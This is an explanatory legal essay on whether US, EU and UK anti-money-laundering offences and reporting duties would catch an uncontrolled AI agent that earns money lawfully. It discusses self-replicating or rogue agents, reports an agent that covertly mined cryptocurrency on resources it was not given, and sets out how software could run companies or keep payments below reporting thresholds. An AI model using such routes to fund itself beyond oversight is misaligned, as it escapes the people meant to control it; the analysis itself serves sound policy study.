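# Lawful Earnings by an AI Agent and Anti-Money-Laundering Rules Built Around Criminal Proceeds

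## What anti-money-laundering rules look for, and what lawful earning by an AI means

Governments use anti-money-laundering law, a set of criminal statutes and banking rules, to try to find the money that crime produces. Money laundering means handling the proceeds of a crime in ways the law forbids, typically to hide where they came from. *The International AML/CFT Standards*, from the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, defines it as making the proceeds of crime appear legitimate. Lawyers call the original crime (such as a drug sale, fraud or bribe) the predicate offence. The proceeds are any property someone obtained or kept as a result of that offence.

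An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, including payment tools, to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. If it earns money honestly, for example by writing code for a client, trading, or selling a service, there is no predicate offence and there are no criminal proceeds. This is true even if nobody controls the agent, and even if it later spends the money on something terrible. How much could banks, regulators and police still notice about that money, and what could they do about it?

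National laws differ in detail but follow a common template. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, adopted its current Recommendations in February 2012 and last amended them in June 2026. They set out one framework for laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction (FATF, 2012). *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, from the Egmont Group, the international association of financial intelligence units, explains that launderers disguise where money came from, while terrorists mostly conceal where it is going and may start with legitimate funds. An AI agent that earns money honestly but plans to use it for harm looks much more like a terrorist financier than a launderer.

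### How a crime turns into a police file

Suppose a man sells drugs for cash and also owns a café. When he opened the café's account, the bank checked his identity, asked what the account was for and formed some idea of what normal activity would look like, a process called customer due diligence. He now pays in his drug money along with the café's takings. That deposit is probably money laundering, because the Congressional Research Service's *Money Laundering* (2026), a guide to the US statutes, lists putting illegal profits into a legitimate business's account among the evidence of an intent to conceal.

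The bank's staff see only the deposits and don't know about the drugs. The US bank examiners' manual, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* (the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US statute on such reporting), describes the software that screens these deposits. Some systems apply fixed rules, such as an alert for repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, the level above which a US bank has to report cash. Others adapt over time and compare customers with their own past activity or with similar customers. A café that deposits three times as much cash as other cafés of its size will probably set off an alert.

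An employee then opens the customer's file and looks for an innocent explanation, such as a street festival or a second branch. If there is none, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to the financial intelligence unit, the national office that receives and analyses these reports. In the United States, this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The report is not an accusation, according to *Suspicious activity reports explained* by ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists. It is also confidential, and banks may not even confirm publicly that it exists. Investigators combine it with information they already hold. According to FinCEN, the data can give them previously unknown addresses, business associates, and banking and travel patterns. The police decide whether to arrest the café owner.

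Many suspicious transactions go through despite these rules. According to FFIEC's manual, no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. The manual also treats continued monitoring after a first report as routine, so a report doesn't necessarily close the account. According to ICIJ, the leaked FinCEN Files contain more than 2,100 reports, mostly from 2011 to 2017, that flagged over $2 trillion in transactions.

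In the café story, the bank noticed that the deposits didn't match the business, and could at most infer a crime from that. Governments built the system to find criminal money, but day to day it flags activity that is unusual for the customer. Lawful transactions can be unusual too, including those involving AI.

### The offence, the duty to report and the duty to identify

"The money laundering rules" can mean any of three different things, and confusing them quickly leads to errors in the argument about AI agents.

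Laundering is itself a crime, and the person who handles the dirty money can be charged with it. The main US statute carries a sentence of up to twenty years in prison. The Congressional Research Service counts several hundred underlying crimes under that statute and its companions. A prosecutor generally has to prove that the money was the proceeds of one of these crimes, except in some cases, notably when someone sends money across the US border to promote a crime.

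Banks, payment firms, exchanges and other businesses that are required to check their customers must also report their suspicions. This duty arises on suspicion, without proof of a crime. A bank can therefore breach the duty even if no laundering took place, and can fulfil it by reporting a customer who turns out to be innocent.

Institutions must also identify their customers, even when they suspect nothing. An honest café owner has to show his passport just as a drug dealer does. A company has no passport, so the bank asks who its beneficial owner is, meaning the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company or account.

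US rules on this last duty are changing. Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, reported in September that FinCEN was preparing a new rule on how banks identify their clients and those clients' owners, even though the administration had eliminated most US reporting of beneficial ownership. FinCEN published a proposal on 19 November. In an investor newsletter, Gayed (2026), in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*, explains that it would end repeat ownership checks when an existing business customer opens another account. The proposal covers 14,554 institutions, and FinCEN estimates that legal entities open roughly 5.46 million accounts a year. A much wider overhaul is also under way, and its comment period closed in June. Gonzalez, Kleiner and Tsao (2026), in *AI And AML*, call it the most significant in a generation.

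The claim that anti-money-laundering rules do not apply to lawful income is, strictly, about the offence of money laundering. Even if it is right about the offence, it may be wrong about reporting or identification requirements, so the offence and each requirement need separate arguments.

### Authorised and uncontrolled agents

Most agents that handle money work for a person or firm. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes products that let an agent make purchases for a consumer over existing payment networks and bank accounts. An authorised agent earns or spends for an identified person or firm that answers for it and that a bank can contact with questions about the account. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls such systems "delegated programs", in which a user launches the agent, sets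 its goal, supplies its computing power, and can stop it by revoking its credentials.

An uncontrolled agent holds and spends money with no person directing it or taking responsibility for it. It may be what Marino and Juels call rogue AI, a system that has escaped human control and is pursuing its own goals. An agent can also become uncontrolled in more ordinary ways. Qu and colleagues imagine an operator who loses interest or disappears while the agent keeps earning, or a developer who releases an agent with its own wallet as an experiment. An uncontrolled agent need not be harmful. Qu and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents that keep whatever objective the developer gave them, such as steady revenue, and such an agent might do nothing worse than undercut human freelancers.

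The two kinds are not always easy to tell apart. Qu and colleagues describe several ways an agent that copies itself could handle its money. If every copy draws on one wallet that the developer set up, he can cut off their funds by emptying it, and it seems fair to treat him as the person in charge. If each copy keeps a private wallet and passes part of its surplus to the developer, he profits without directing anything. He might still be liable, since responsibility for what software does usually falls on developers, deployers or operators. If each copy keeps its own wallet and all its revenue, there may be no person who controls the money or profits from it, and so nobody who could truthfully be named as the beneficial owner on a form.

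### What "lawful" covers

Earnings are lawful in the narrow sense used here if the work is real, the client gets what they paid for, and the agent steals nothing. Code that runs, a trade at the market price and a data feed that delivers the data all qualify, but phishing and pyramid schemes do not. A harder example comes from Alibaba. Marino and Juels recount that researchers there discovered one of their agents had opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without any instruction to do so. The agent cheated no customer, but nobody had given it the computing power for that purpose, so the coins would not count as lawful earnings.

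"Lawful" also describes only the earning, not how the agent got its account at a bank or on a freelance site, or where the money goes. An agent that signed up with somebody else's passport has created a legal problem for whichever human a court can hold responsible, however good the agent's code is.

### Why honest income is the awkward case

AI safety researchers are interested in money because it would let an agent keep running after its sponsor is gone. In July 2023 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed a threat model called "autonomous replication and adaptation", which concerns whether agents can acquire resources, copy themselves and cope with new obstacles in the real world. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) notes that METR did not require the AI to escape its developer or steal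 its own weights (the numbers that make up the model). Evaluators now commonly treat the ability to acquire resources as dangerous in itself, and Marino and Juels report that some tests check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet.

The money in these scenarios tends to come from crime. Anthropic's variant of METR's threat model lists accumulating resources alongside exploiting security vulnerabilities and deceiving humans. Marino and Juels's running example is an agent that launches a pyramid scheme. Such cases are easy for anti-money-laundering purposes because victims may complain, investigators have a crime to start from, and the takings are criminal proceeds. When an agent earns money lawfully, a satisfied client has no reason to report it. Anyone who judges the financial controls by fraud scenarios will therefore tend to overrate them.

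Qu and colleagues treat honest income, such as from freelancing or trading, as a serious possibility, but doubt that it would always stay honest. An agent that optimises for revenue may find that illicit work pays better and drift towards it. They also concede that the evidence for self-supporting agents was thin when they wrote, in April 2026. Even leading agents had succeeded only about 2.5% of the time on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of end-to-end freelance projects. That result dates from 2025, which is old for this field. Their better reply is that an agent needs only one narrow line of work that pays, rather than general skill at freelancing, and can go through periods without income.

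### A worked case

In a hypothetical case, an uncontrolled agent takes in $6,000 a month from three lawful sources and pays $3,500 of it to a cloud provider for the computers it runs on.

| Invented monthly flow | Amount |
|---|---|
| Freelance coding | $3,000 in |
| Trading gains | $1,000 in |
| Sales of a data service | $2,000 in |
| Cloud provider | $3,500 out |
| Left over | $2,500 |

These are modest sums. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (Noever and McKee, 2025) builds a benchmark from freelance job postings with a median fixed price of around $250, so $3,000 is about a dozen jobs at that price. Qu and colleagues cite one system whose maker reports running costs of roughly a dollar an hour in some configurations. At that rate, the $3,500 cloud bill would pay for nearly five copies working around the clock for a month.

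Qu and colleagues count an agent as self-funding once its expected revenue over some period covers its operating costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The terms on the right are the costs of running the model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures and retries. If the $3,500 covers all of these, the invented agent meets the condition with $2,500 left over each month, or $30,000 a year. It would be at the second of the four levels of independence that Qu and colleagues describe, because it covers its own costs but still depends on a host. The agent would stop if the cloud provider shut the machine down, whatever its balance.

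The income could arrive in a bank account, at a crypto exchange, or in a wallet of stablecoins (crypto tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar). If it all went to one American bank, one month's total would exceed $5,000, the threshold at which banks must report most suspicious transactions, according to FFIEC's manual. If it were split by source across three institutions, no stream would reach that amount within the month. The table lists trading income as a net gain, so the trading account could show far larger sums going in and out. The table would look the same whether the remaining $2,500 paid for more server time or for an attack.

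## The view that lawful earnings fall outside the rules

On the simplest view, anti-money-laundering law does not apply to the worked case, because the agent's $6,000 a month is not the proceeds of any crime, whatever the money later pays for. This is very nearly right about the criminal offence of money laundering.

### The elements of the offence

The main US money-laundering offence is section 1956(a)(1) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. To convict, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant conducted or attempted a financial transaction, that the money in it was in fact the proceeds of a listed crime, that the defendant knew it came from some kind of crime, and that the defendant acted for one of several purposes.

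The transaction is easy to prove. The term covers purchases, sales, loans, gifts, deposits and transfers, and nearly any of these qualifies if it moves funds in a way that affects interstate or foreign commerce. A client's $250 payment for a piece of code and the agent's $3,500 payment to its cloud provider would probably both qualify.

The case fails because the agent's earnings are not proceeds of "specified unlawful activity", the statute's name for its list of crimes. The list includes murder, computer fraud, destroying aircraft and giving material support to terrorists, but not selling working code. Some of the worst things an agent could pay for with its savings are on the list, but this doesn't help the prosecutor, because the money must come from a listed crime. Spending lawful earnings on one doesn't meet that requirement.

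The knowledge requirement isn't met for the same reason. The defendant must know that the money came from a felony under state, federal or foreign law, though he needn't know which felony. Nobody in the worked case, including the client, bank and cloud provider, can know this, because the money didn't come from a felony.

The agent's conduct looks worst on the question of purpose. The forbidden purposes include promoting a listed crime, avoiding a reporting requirement, and concealing the source, ownership or control of the proceeds. An uncontrolled agent may well hide from its bank that no human controls the account, and it may be saving up for an attack. But a bad purpose can't substitute for criminal proceeds. The statute covers hiding who controls such proceeds, and an intent to promote crime counts only if the money already comes from crime.

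Section 1957 of the U.S. Code, *Engaging in monetary transactions in property derived from specified unlawful activity*, has no purpose requirement. It makes it an offence to knowingly put more than $10,000 of criminally derived property through a financial institution, if the property comes from a listed crime. With $2,500 left over each month, the agent would pass $10,000 in its fifth month and could then make a large enough transfer. But the U.S. Code (2020) defines "criminally derived property" as property that is, or comes from, the proceeds of a criminal offence. The agent's earnings are lawful, so this charge fails for the same reason as the first.

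Congress has made exceptions that cover some lawfully earned money intended for a crime, notably money crossing the US border and money for terrorists. The former US prosecutor Stefan Cassella has proposed going further. Neither the exceptions nor his proposal changes the two offences above.

The argument depends on the agent staying honest in everything it does. Under section 1956, a transaction involves proceeds if it belongs to a set of parallel or dependent transactions, all part of a single plan, and any one of them involves proceeds. If the agent's $1,000 of trading gains came from securities fraud, a prosecutor could argue that the payments for coding were part of the same plan. Computer fraud is also on the statute's list of crimes, so coins that an agent mined on a server it had broken into would probably be proceeds. Qu and colleagues worry that a revenue-seeking agent may drift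 into illicit work, which would limit how many agents this view covers and for how long.

### How much of a crime's money counts as "proceeds"

For more than twenty years, section 1956 did not define "proceeds," its most important word. The U.S. Supreme Court took up the dispute over the word's meaning in *United States v. Santos* (2008).

Efrain Santos ran an illegal lottery in Indiana from the 1970s until 1994. His runners took bets in bars and restaurants, kept 15% to 25% as commission and passed the rest to collectors, who brought it to Santos. He used this money to pay the collectors and the winning gamblers. Prosecutors charged these payments as money laundering, arguing that he was using the lottery's proceeds to promote it. The trial court sentenced him to 60 months in prison for the gambling offences and 210 months for laundering.

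Justice Scalia, writing for four of the nine justices, concluded that "proceeds" meant profits, not receipts. Dictionaries supported both readings, and under the rule of lenity, courts resolve an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. He also described what the defence had called a "merger problem". Nearly every lottery pays its winners, so if receipts counted, nearly everyone who ran an illegal one would also be a money launderer. The laundering charge would add up to twenty years to the sentence for an offence with a five-year maximum.

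Justice Stevens cast the fifth vote on narrower grounds. He thought that money a gambling business spends on essential expenses was not proceeds, but that Congress had meant gross revenue to count as proceeds when the crime was selling contraband. As the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Santos* explains, there was no majority without him, so the ruling did not settle on one meaning of "proceeds" for every crime.

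Jimmy Gurulé, a law professor at Notre Dame, complained that drug traffickers and terrorist financiers must be breathing "a huge sigh of relief". Congress evidently shared some of his concern. Under the Fraud Enforcement and Recovery Act of 20 May 2009, proceeds now means any property that someone derives, obtains or retains through unlawful activity, directly or indirectly, "including the gross receipts of such activity".

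If the agent's whole $6,000 a month came from an illegal lottery, the profits reading would count only the roughly $2,500 left after the cloud bill as proceeds. Under the 2009 definition, all $6,000 would be proceeds, and paying the cloud provider to keep the lottery running could itself be laundering. An honest agent has no proceeds on either reading, because the justices disagreed about how much of a crime's money to count but all assumed there was a crime.

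Section 1956 lists tax evasion among the forbidden purposes but not among the crimes that produce proceeds. An uncontrolled agent probably pays no tax and so "retains" money owed to the government, but an American prosecutor would have to find some other offence, such as fraud, underlying the unpaid tax.

### Definitions outside the United States

Other laws count more crimes than the American list does, and some require less knowledge.

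| Law | Earlier crimes that count | What the handler must know |
|---|---|---|
| US section 1956 | Offences on a long list | That the money came from some felony |
| FATF Recommendation 3 | All serious offences, with the widest possible range | That it came from crime, which a court may infer from the facts |
| Directive (EU) 2018/1673 | Generally any offence with a maximum sentence above one year, plus named categories | That it came from criminal activity; member states may also punish mere suspicion |
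| UK Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, section 340 | Any offence at all | Knowledge or suspicion |

FATF's standard does not require a conviction for the earlier crime, and the EU directive lets a court convict someone of laundering without establishing every detail of that crime. These rules help a prosecutor prove laundering only if an earlier crime took place.

The British definition comes closest to covering the agent's earnings. Under section 340, property is criminal if it is someone's benefit from criminal conduct, and a person benefits if he obtains property "as a result of or in connection with" that conduct. Suppose a human helper lies to a British bank about who controls the agent's account. The lie may be fraud, and "in connection with" is loose enough for a prosecutor to argue that it covers the coding fees. I don't think a court would find this argument very attractive, since the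 clients paid for the code and would have paid the same into any other account.

Tax offences are more likely to bring an agent's lawful earnings within the rules in Europe than in the United States. The EU directive lists tax crimes among the offences it covers, and in Britain any offence can give rise to criminal property. If the agent trades through a company, the company owes tax. If somebody dishonestly evades that tax, at least the unpaid amount could count as criminal property, though the rest of the income would still be clean.

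### Why the law took this shape

In 1970, before money laundering was a crime, Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act, which made banks keep records and report large cash transactions. This gave investigators a paper trail for tax and criminal cases. A banker who took a drug dealer's cash and filed the right forms could not yet be charged with laundering, though a prosecutor might have charged him under conspiracy or tax law.

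Congress created the offence in the *Money Laundering Control Act*, part of a large anti-drug statute dated 27 October 1986 in the U.S. Code. It wanted to take the profit out of drug trafficking. A trafficking organisation can replace an arrested dealer, but it still has to bank or spend its takings, and the new offence put the people who helped it do so at risk of prison. Stevens found the same priorities in the legislative history when he reviewed it in *Santos*. The history was clear about drug sales and organised crime but did not help with a stand-alone gambling business.

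The international rules also began with drug money. A 1988 United Nations convention required countries to criminalise laundering it, and governments set up FATF the following year. Governments then expanded the rules mostly by repeatedly adding predicate offences, such as fraud, corruption and tax crimes, but they kept the requirement that the money come from a listed offence.

Scalia hinted at a different rationale in his opinion. He wrote that Congress might reasonably have feared that criminals would leverage one crime into the next, and punished laundering harshly for that reason. This concern is about how money will be used, so it applies equally to an agent saving its freelance earnings for an attack. But the statute addresses the concern only through a test of where the money came from.

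There is a decent argument for leaving lawful earnings outside the rules. Evidence can establish whether a past crime happened. A general offence based on where money is going would have to rest on proof of what its owner was planning, because almost every wage earner's account holds enough money to pay for some crime. Someone who holds this view can therefore argue that lawmakers left lawful earnings alone on purpose, and that an AI agent's lawful earnings are no different.

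### Companies with no humans in them

An AI agent that earns money honestly still needs a legal identity to earn it under. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the American law professor Lynn LoPucki argues that a company could provide one. The law treats a program as property, so a program can't own anything or make a contract, but a company can do both, and a program can run the company. A program that poses as a human being has to rely on fraud, which somebody may discover. According to LoPucki, it could instead set up any number of companies without breaking any law. If he is right, the agent can avoid fraud, the crime that would most obviously undermine its claim to honest earnings.

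He builds on a technique that another law professor, Shawn Bayern, developed for limited liability companies (LLCs), a common and flexible type of American company. A person sets up two LLCs with agreements that put the software in charge of both, makes each company a member, or owner, of the other, and then withdraws. Each company still has a member, as the statutes require, but neither has a human member.

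LoPucki tried something similar. He formed a Delaware corporation, BA 230 Corporation, whose founding document gave it no board of directors and put an LLC in charge. Delaware accepted its 2016 annual report without naming a director, and in August 2017 the state's website still showed the corporation in good standing. This tested only the paperwork, since LoPucki had set up the corporation and filed its report. Lawyers also disagree about the law. Matthew Scherer has argued that LLCs without members can exist only briefly, and LoPucki has doubts about them too, though he thinks the two-company version works. Bayern (2019) defended his reading of the statutes in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*.

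The cost would not be much of an obstacle. LoPucki gives $70 as the lowest price for forming a company, so one month's surplus in the worked case would pay for forming 35 companies.

His most relevant claim here is that governments can't tell which companies have non-human controllers because they don't know who controls companies in general. Delaware requires the names of the person who files the papers, an agent who receives legal documents and a contact for that agent, and none of them has to know who the owner is. He also cites experiments by J.C. Sharman and colleagues, who sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms in 181 countries. Nearly half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all.

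This is strong evidence about forming companies, but the agent in the worked case also needs somewhere to receive its money. In an earlier experiment, which LoPucki also describes, Sharman emailed 54 firms in 22 countries. Seventeen were willing to form a company without independently confirming who he was, but only two of those would also supply an anonymous bank account. Sharman did get an online account for a Nevada company at one of the five largest US banks, using a plain scan of a driving licence that showed an old address. The check was lax, but the bank still got a real person's name. A program would need a forged licence or a willing human, and forgery is the kind of crime that the company was supposed to make unnecessary. An agent might still find a firm that would supply an anonymous account, because it can email a lot of them.

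A willing human doesn't fully solve the problem either. FATF's definition of a beneficial owner includes only human beings, so where the law requires disclosure, someone has to either admit that software controls the company or falsely name a person. LoPucki accepts this and thinks a disclosure rule is probably the best available way to find these companies. He adds that front men usually confess when the police come after them.

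In 2018 LoPucki thought the American bill to require companies to name their owners had little chance of passing. Congress passed such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in January 2021, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting. So LoPucki was wrong about Congress but roughly right about the result for most American companies. Banks have separately had to ask company customers about their owners since May 2018, and FinCEN's new proposal would still require them to ask once.

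LoPucki underrates how much harder it is to find an honest agent than the criminal companies that worry him most. He expects companies run by software to prosper first in crime, and he imagines investigators testing whether the humans named by their suspects are really in control. That is a reasonable way to unmask a company already under suspicion, but a company that delivers working code and pays its cloud bill gives the police no reason to investigate its front man.

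His article also raises the awkward question of whether the rules cover money made by dishonest agents. If someone launches a program with a general goal, such as making money, and gives up control, prosecutors may be unable to prove that he intended the crimes it goes on to commit. Legal writers call this the accountability gap. Section 1956 requires an act that constitutes an offence, and many offences, including most frauds, require a guilty mind. Taken literally, this could mean that even money an uncontrolled agent stole was not the proceeds of a crime. A court would have good reason to avoid that result, perhaps by finding that someone had been reckless or had knowingly helped. Still, lawful earnings may not be the only money that falls outside the rules.

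### What regulators have written about AI

Regulators have paid a lot of attention to AI recently, but mostly as a tool for human criminals. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a December 2025 survey of emerging risks, covers AI under the existing categories of laundering, terrorist financing and weapons financing. Two of its main concerns, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Releases AI and Deepfakes Horizon Scan* (2026), are deepfakes that defeat banks' identity checks and "synthetic" identities that mix real and invented personal data. In *FATF Publications* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Law passed the survey on to regulated dealers and described it as a warning about exploitation by illicit actors.

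AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence unit, reports a similar picture. Its *Money laundering update 2026*, published in May 2026, describes criminals who use AI to obscure where illicit money came from, and the agency expects AI to improve laundering methods that imitate legitimate customers. Its chief executive, Brendan Thomas, talked about forged documents, fabricated identities and the proceeds of scams, according to Bloomberg Government's *Australia Watchdog Says Money Launderers Ramping Up AI for Scams* (2026). How common any of this is remains unclear, because AUSTRAC did not estimate how much Australian laundering involves AI, according to Finance Magnates' *AUSTRAC Names AI and Virtual Assets as New Laundering Layer*.

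These priorities make sense, since criminals are already using the technology and self-supporting agents are still mostly hypothetical. But they give banks little practice at noticing an agent that has no need to forge records. Swain (2026), discussing the same subject as the FATF survey, warns that AI could produce an elaborate fake paper trail to make black money look legitimate. The agent in the worked case has a real paper trail and real clients who would confirm every invoice.

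Some of the official work would apply even to an AI agent that earns its money lawfully. A deepfake that gets past a bank's identity check is just as much of a problem if the customer then earns money honestly. FATF's survey also covers terrorist financing, which can use money that doesn't come from crime.

### Where the view is weaker

The view is much less convincing about banks' duties to file reports and identify account owners, since neither duty depends on proof of a crime. The agent's invoices might be enough to defeat a laundering charge, but the bank would still need to find out which human owns the account.

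## The view that unusual conduct is reportable whatever the source of the money

An employee who reviews the agent's account at a US bank has to work out whether the payments make sense for this customer, but not whether anybody laundered money. If the payments don't make sense and she can't find out why, the bank must generally file a suspicious activity report. On this view, the rules can apply to an AI agent with lawful earnings, because lawful money can also move in ways the bank can't explain.

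### The American rule for banks

The duty is in section 1020.320 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, part of the US government's online edition of the code, gives the text as it stood on 7 August 2026. A bank must report a transaction if it involves or adds up to at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that at least one of these descriptions fits:

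- The money comes from illegal activity, or the customer is disguising money that does, as part of a plan to break federal law or avoid a reporting requirement.
- Somebody designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's rules, for example by splitting a large cash deposit into several small ones.
- The transaction has "no business or apparent lawful purpose", or is out of character for this customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts.

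Only the illegal-funds test depends on where the money came from. Suppose a retired teacher starts sending $8,000 of her savings each month to a new company abroad, and the bank can't find a reason in her file or get one from her. Although nobody doubts that she earned the money by teaching, the bank has to report the payments because they are out of character and it can't explain them. The words "has reason to suspect" also mean that a bank can break the rule even if nobody there suspected anything, as long as its staff could see the warning signs.

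The filing deadlines fit this view too. A bank normally has 30 days to file after it first detects the relevant facts. If it has no suspect when it detects them, it can take another 30 days to look for one, but it must file within 60 days of detection even if it finds no one. A bank can therefore report an account without knowing who is behind it, including an account run by an AI agent with no person behind it.

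Banks also have good reason to file when they are unsure. The rule protects them from liability for their reports, including voluntary ones, whereas failing to file can violate the Bank Secrecy Act.

The main textual difficulty is the rule's opening sentence, which limits the duty to suspicious transactions "relevant to a possible violation of law or regulation". This phrase arguably governs everything after it, so a bank need not report a transaction that is merely odd. That reading is fair, but it doesn't protect the agent much, because the violation only has to be possible, it can be of any law or regulation, and the bank doesn't have to name it. A bank that can't explain a payment usually can't rule out a violation either. An uncontrolled agent's account also probably involves some violation, such as a false statement about who owns it, even if every dollar in it was lawfully earned.

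### Payment firms and crypto exchanges

Money services businesses, a US category that includes money transmitters, cheque cashers and most crypto exchanges, have their own rule, section 1022.320 (eCFR, *Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions*). The threshold is only $2,000, or $5,000 for companies that review their records of money orders and traveller's cheques. The illegal-funds and evasion tests are nearly the same as for banks.

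Money services businesses face a narrower test for unexplained activity. They must report a transaction that serves no business or apparent lawful purpose and that they can't explain, but not one that is merely out of character for the customer. This difference fits with how much each kind of business has to know about its customers. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule*, the US customer due diligence rule applies to banks, securities brokers, mutual funds and some commodities firms. Money services businesses are not on that list, and many of their customers may come in only once, so they may have no usual pattern to compare a transaction with.

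Money services businesses are subject to a test that banks are not. They must report a transaction if they have reason to suspect that somebody is using the business "to facilitate criminal activity", even if the money is entirely lawful. If the agent sent $2,000 of its coding fees to a seller of stolen passwords, and the payment firm had reason to suspect what the seller was selling, the firm would have to report the payment. A bank would probably have to report a similar payment of $5,000 or more, but only on the less direct ground that the payment had no apparent lawful purpose.

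In the worked case, splitting the income by source keeps each stream below the banks' $5,000 threshold for the month. At three money services businesses, however, the $3,000 from coding and the $2,000 from data sales would both reach the lower threshold. Neither rule sets a period over which to add up transactions, so a bank that looked at a longer period would find more than $5,000 in coding fees by the second month. A transaction that reaches the threshold must still meet one of the tests to be reportable.

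### Attempts to change the thresholds in 2026

Politicians and officials discussed higher thresholds for much of 2026, but the existing ones stayed in place. Senator Kennedy's office, in *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape* (2025), complained that Congress had not updated them in more than fifty years. The senators' bill would raise the thresholds for suspicious activity reports and for the separate reports on large cash transactions, the latter from $10,000 to $30,000. BillTrack50's page on the bill, *STREAMLINE Act* (2025), lists no step after it went to committee on 20 October 2025. Loudermilk's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) proposed the same cash increase in the House.

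The overhaul of compliance programmes that FinCEN proposed in April would leave both kinds of report unchanged, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026). In July, Roland (2026) reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* that the agency's director, Andrea Gacki, had told Congress that senior Treasury officials were discussing the thresholds.

According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went a little further on 15 September, telling a House committee that the Treasury was working on higher thresholds and on giving banks credit for how long they have known a customer. He gave no figures or timetable.

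A single month of the agent's income would fall below any bank threshold above $6,000. Credit for long relationships could matter more, because an agent doesn't get bored or need money in a hurry. It could run an unremarkable account for years and look like the kind of customer a bank knows well.

### Reports on cash

US institutions must also file a currency transaction report for cash transactions over $10,000, even if staff suspect nothing. A bank must file one for an honest café as well as for a drug dealer. On its face this is the broadest reporting duty, since neither the source of the money nor its purpose matters.

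The currency reporting rule hardly affects an AI agent, because the agent's clients pay electronically and stablecoins don't count as currency under the rule. The agent would need a human helper to withdraw cash, and a helper who took out the $2,500 surplus at a bank each month would be far below the reporting threshold. The same withdrawal could be reported at some money services businesses near the Mexican border. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* describes a temporary order that runs from September 2026 to March 2027. It requires reports on cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000 in listed parts of Texas and New Mexico, including parts of El Paso County. The order is aimed at drug cartels, so any report on an agent's helper would be incidental.

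### Examining and reporting in the European Union

From July 2027, banks in all EU member states will follow a single rulebook, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which treats examining a transaction and reporting it as separate duties.

Article 34(2) requires a bank to examine any transaction that is complex or unusually large, follows an unusual pattern, or has no apparent economic or lawful purpose. The bank must look at where the money came from, where it is going and what the transaction is for. This duty has no minimum amount and applies even if the bank doesn't suspect a crime. The test is close to the American one for unexplained activity, but it leads to an examination inside the bank, which the bank doesn't necessarily report to anyone outside.

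Under Article 69, a bank must report if it knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect that funds or activities are the proceeds of criminal activity, or are related to terrorist financing or criminal activity (Springlex, *Article 69 Reporting of suspicions*, 2024, unofficial copy). Again there is no minimum amount. So a European bank would have to examine the retired teacher's payments abroad, but unlike an American bank with the same file, it would not have to report them if it found them baffling and saw no sign of a crime.

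The gap between the two systems is probably smaller in practice. A suspicion under Article 69 can rest on the size or pattern of transactions, the destination or use of the money, or a mismatch with what the bank knows about the customer. A cautious compliance officer who can't explain a transaction could often find grounds to suspect a crime without much difficulty. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, has until 10 July 2027 to publish guidelines on suspicious behaviour, which may settle how much more than an unexplained transaction a suspicion requires.

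Article 69 also extends beyond criminal proceeds because it covers funds "related to" criminal activity. A bank would therefore have to report lawfully earned money if it had grounds to suspect that the customer was about to spend it on a crime. The directive that the regulation replaces covers proceeds and money related to terrorist financing, but does not use "related to" for other crimes. This may be the most important change in the new text for an agent with lawful earnings and harmful aims.

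A bank that can't complete its checks on a customer, including identifying the beneficial owner, must turn the customer away or end the relationship, and must consider making a report. Under Article 69, it must also report any suspicion that arises from that failure. These duties apply even if the customer's invoices are honest.

### The narrower British duty

Britain's main reporting duty is in section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002. Someone who works in banking or another regulated business commits an offence if he knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect that another person is engaged in money laundering and doesn't report it as soon as practicable. He can go to prison for up to five years.

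The threshold for suspicion is low. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), a case under an earlier laundering statute, the Court of Appeal held that a person suspects something if he thinks there is a more than fanciful possibility that it is true. But section 330 is about laundering, so the suspicion must be that someone is dealing with criminal property. A banker who thinks a customer's money is legitimate but its movements are very strange has no duty to report under section 330. A parallel duty in the Terrorism Act 2000 covers terrorist financing.

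Section 330 therefore gives this view the least support, although Britain defines criminal property so broadly that suspected tax evasion by the company behind the agent would be enough to require a report. The term "another person" also excludes computer programs, but because it covers companies and any human who fronts for the agent, the exclusion would matter only for an agent that had neither.

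The table shows which duties depend on a suspected crime.

| Duty | Smallest amount | Must the institution suspect a crime? |
|---|---|---|
| US bank report: illegal funds | $5,000 | Yes |
| US bank report: evasion of the rules | $5,000 | Only the evasion itself |
| US bank report: unexplained activity | $5,000 | No, but some violation of law must be possible |
| US money services business report: no apparent purpose | $2,000 | No, but some violation of law must be possible |
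| US money services business report: facilitating crime | $2,000 | Yes, but the money can be lawful |
| US currency report | Over $10,000 in cash | No |
| EU duty to examine (Article 34) | None | No |
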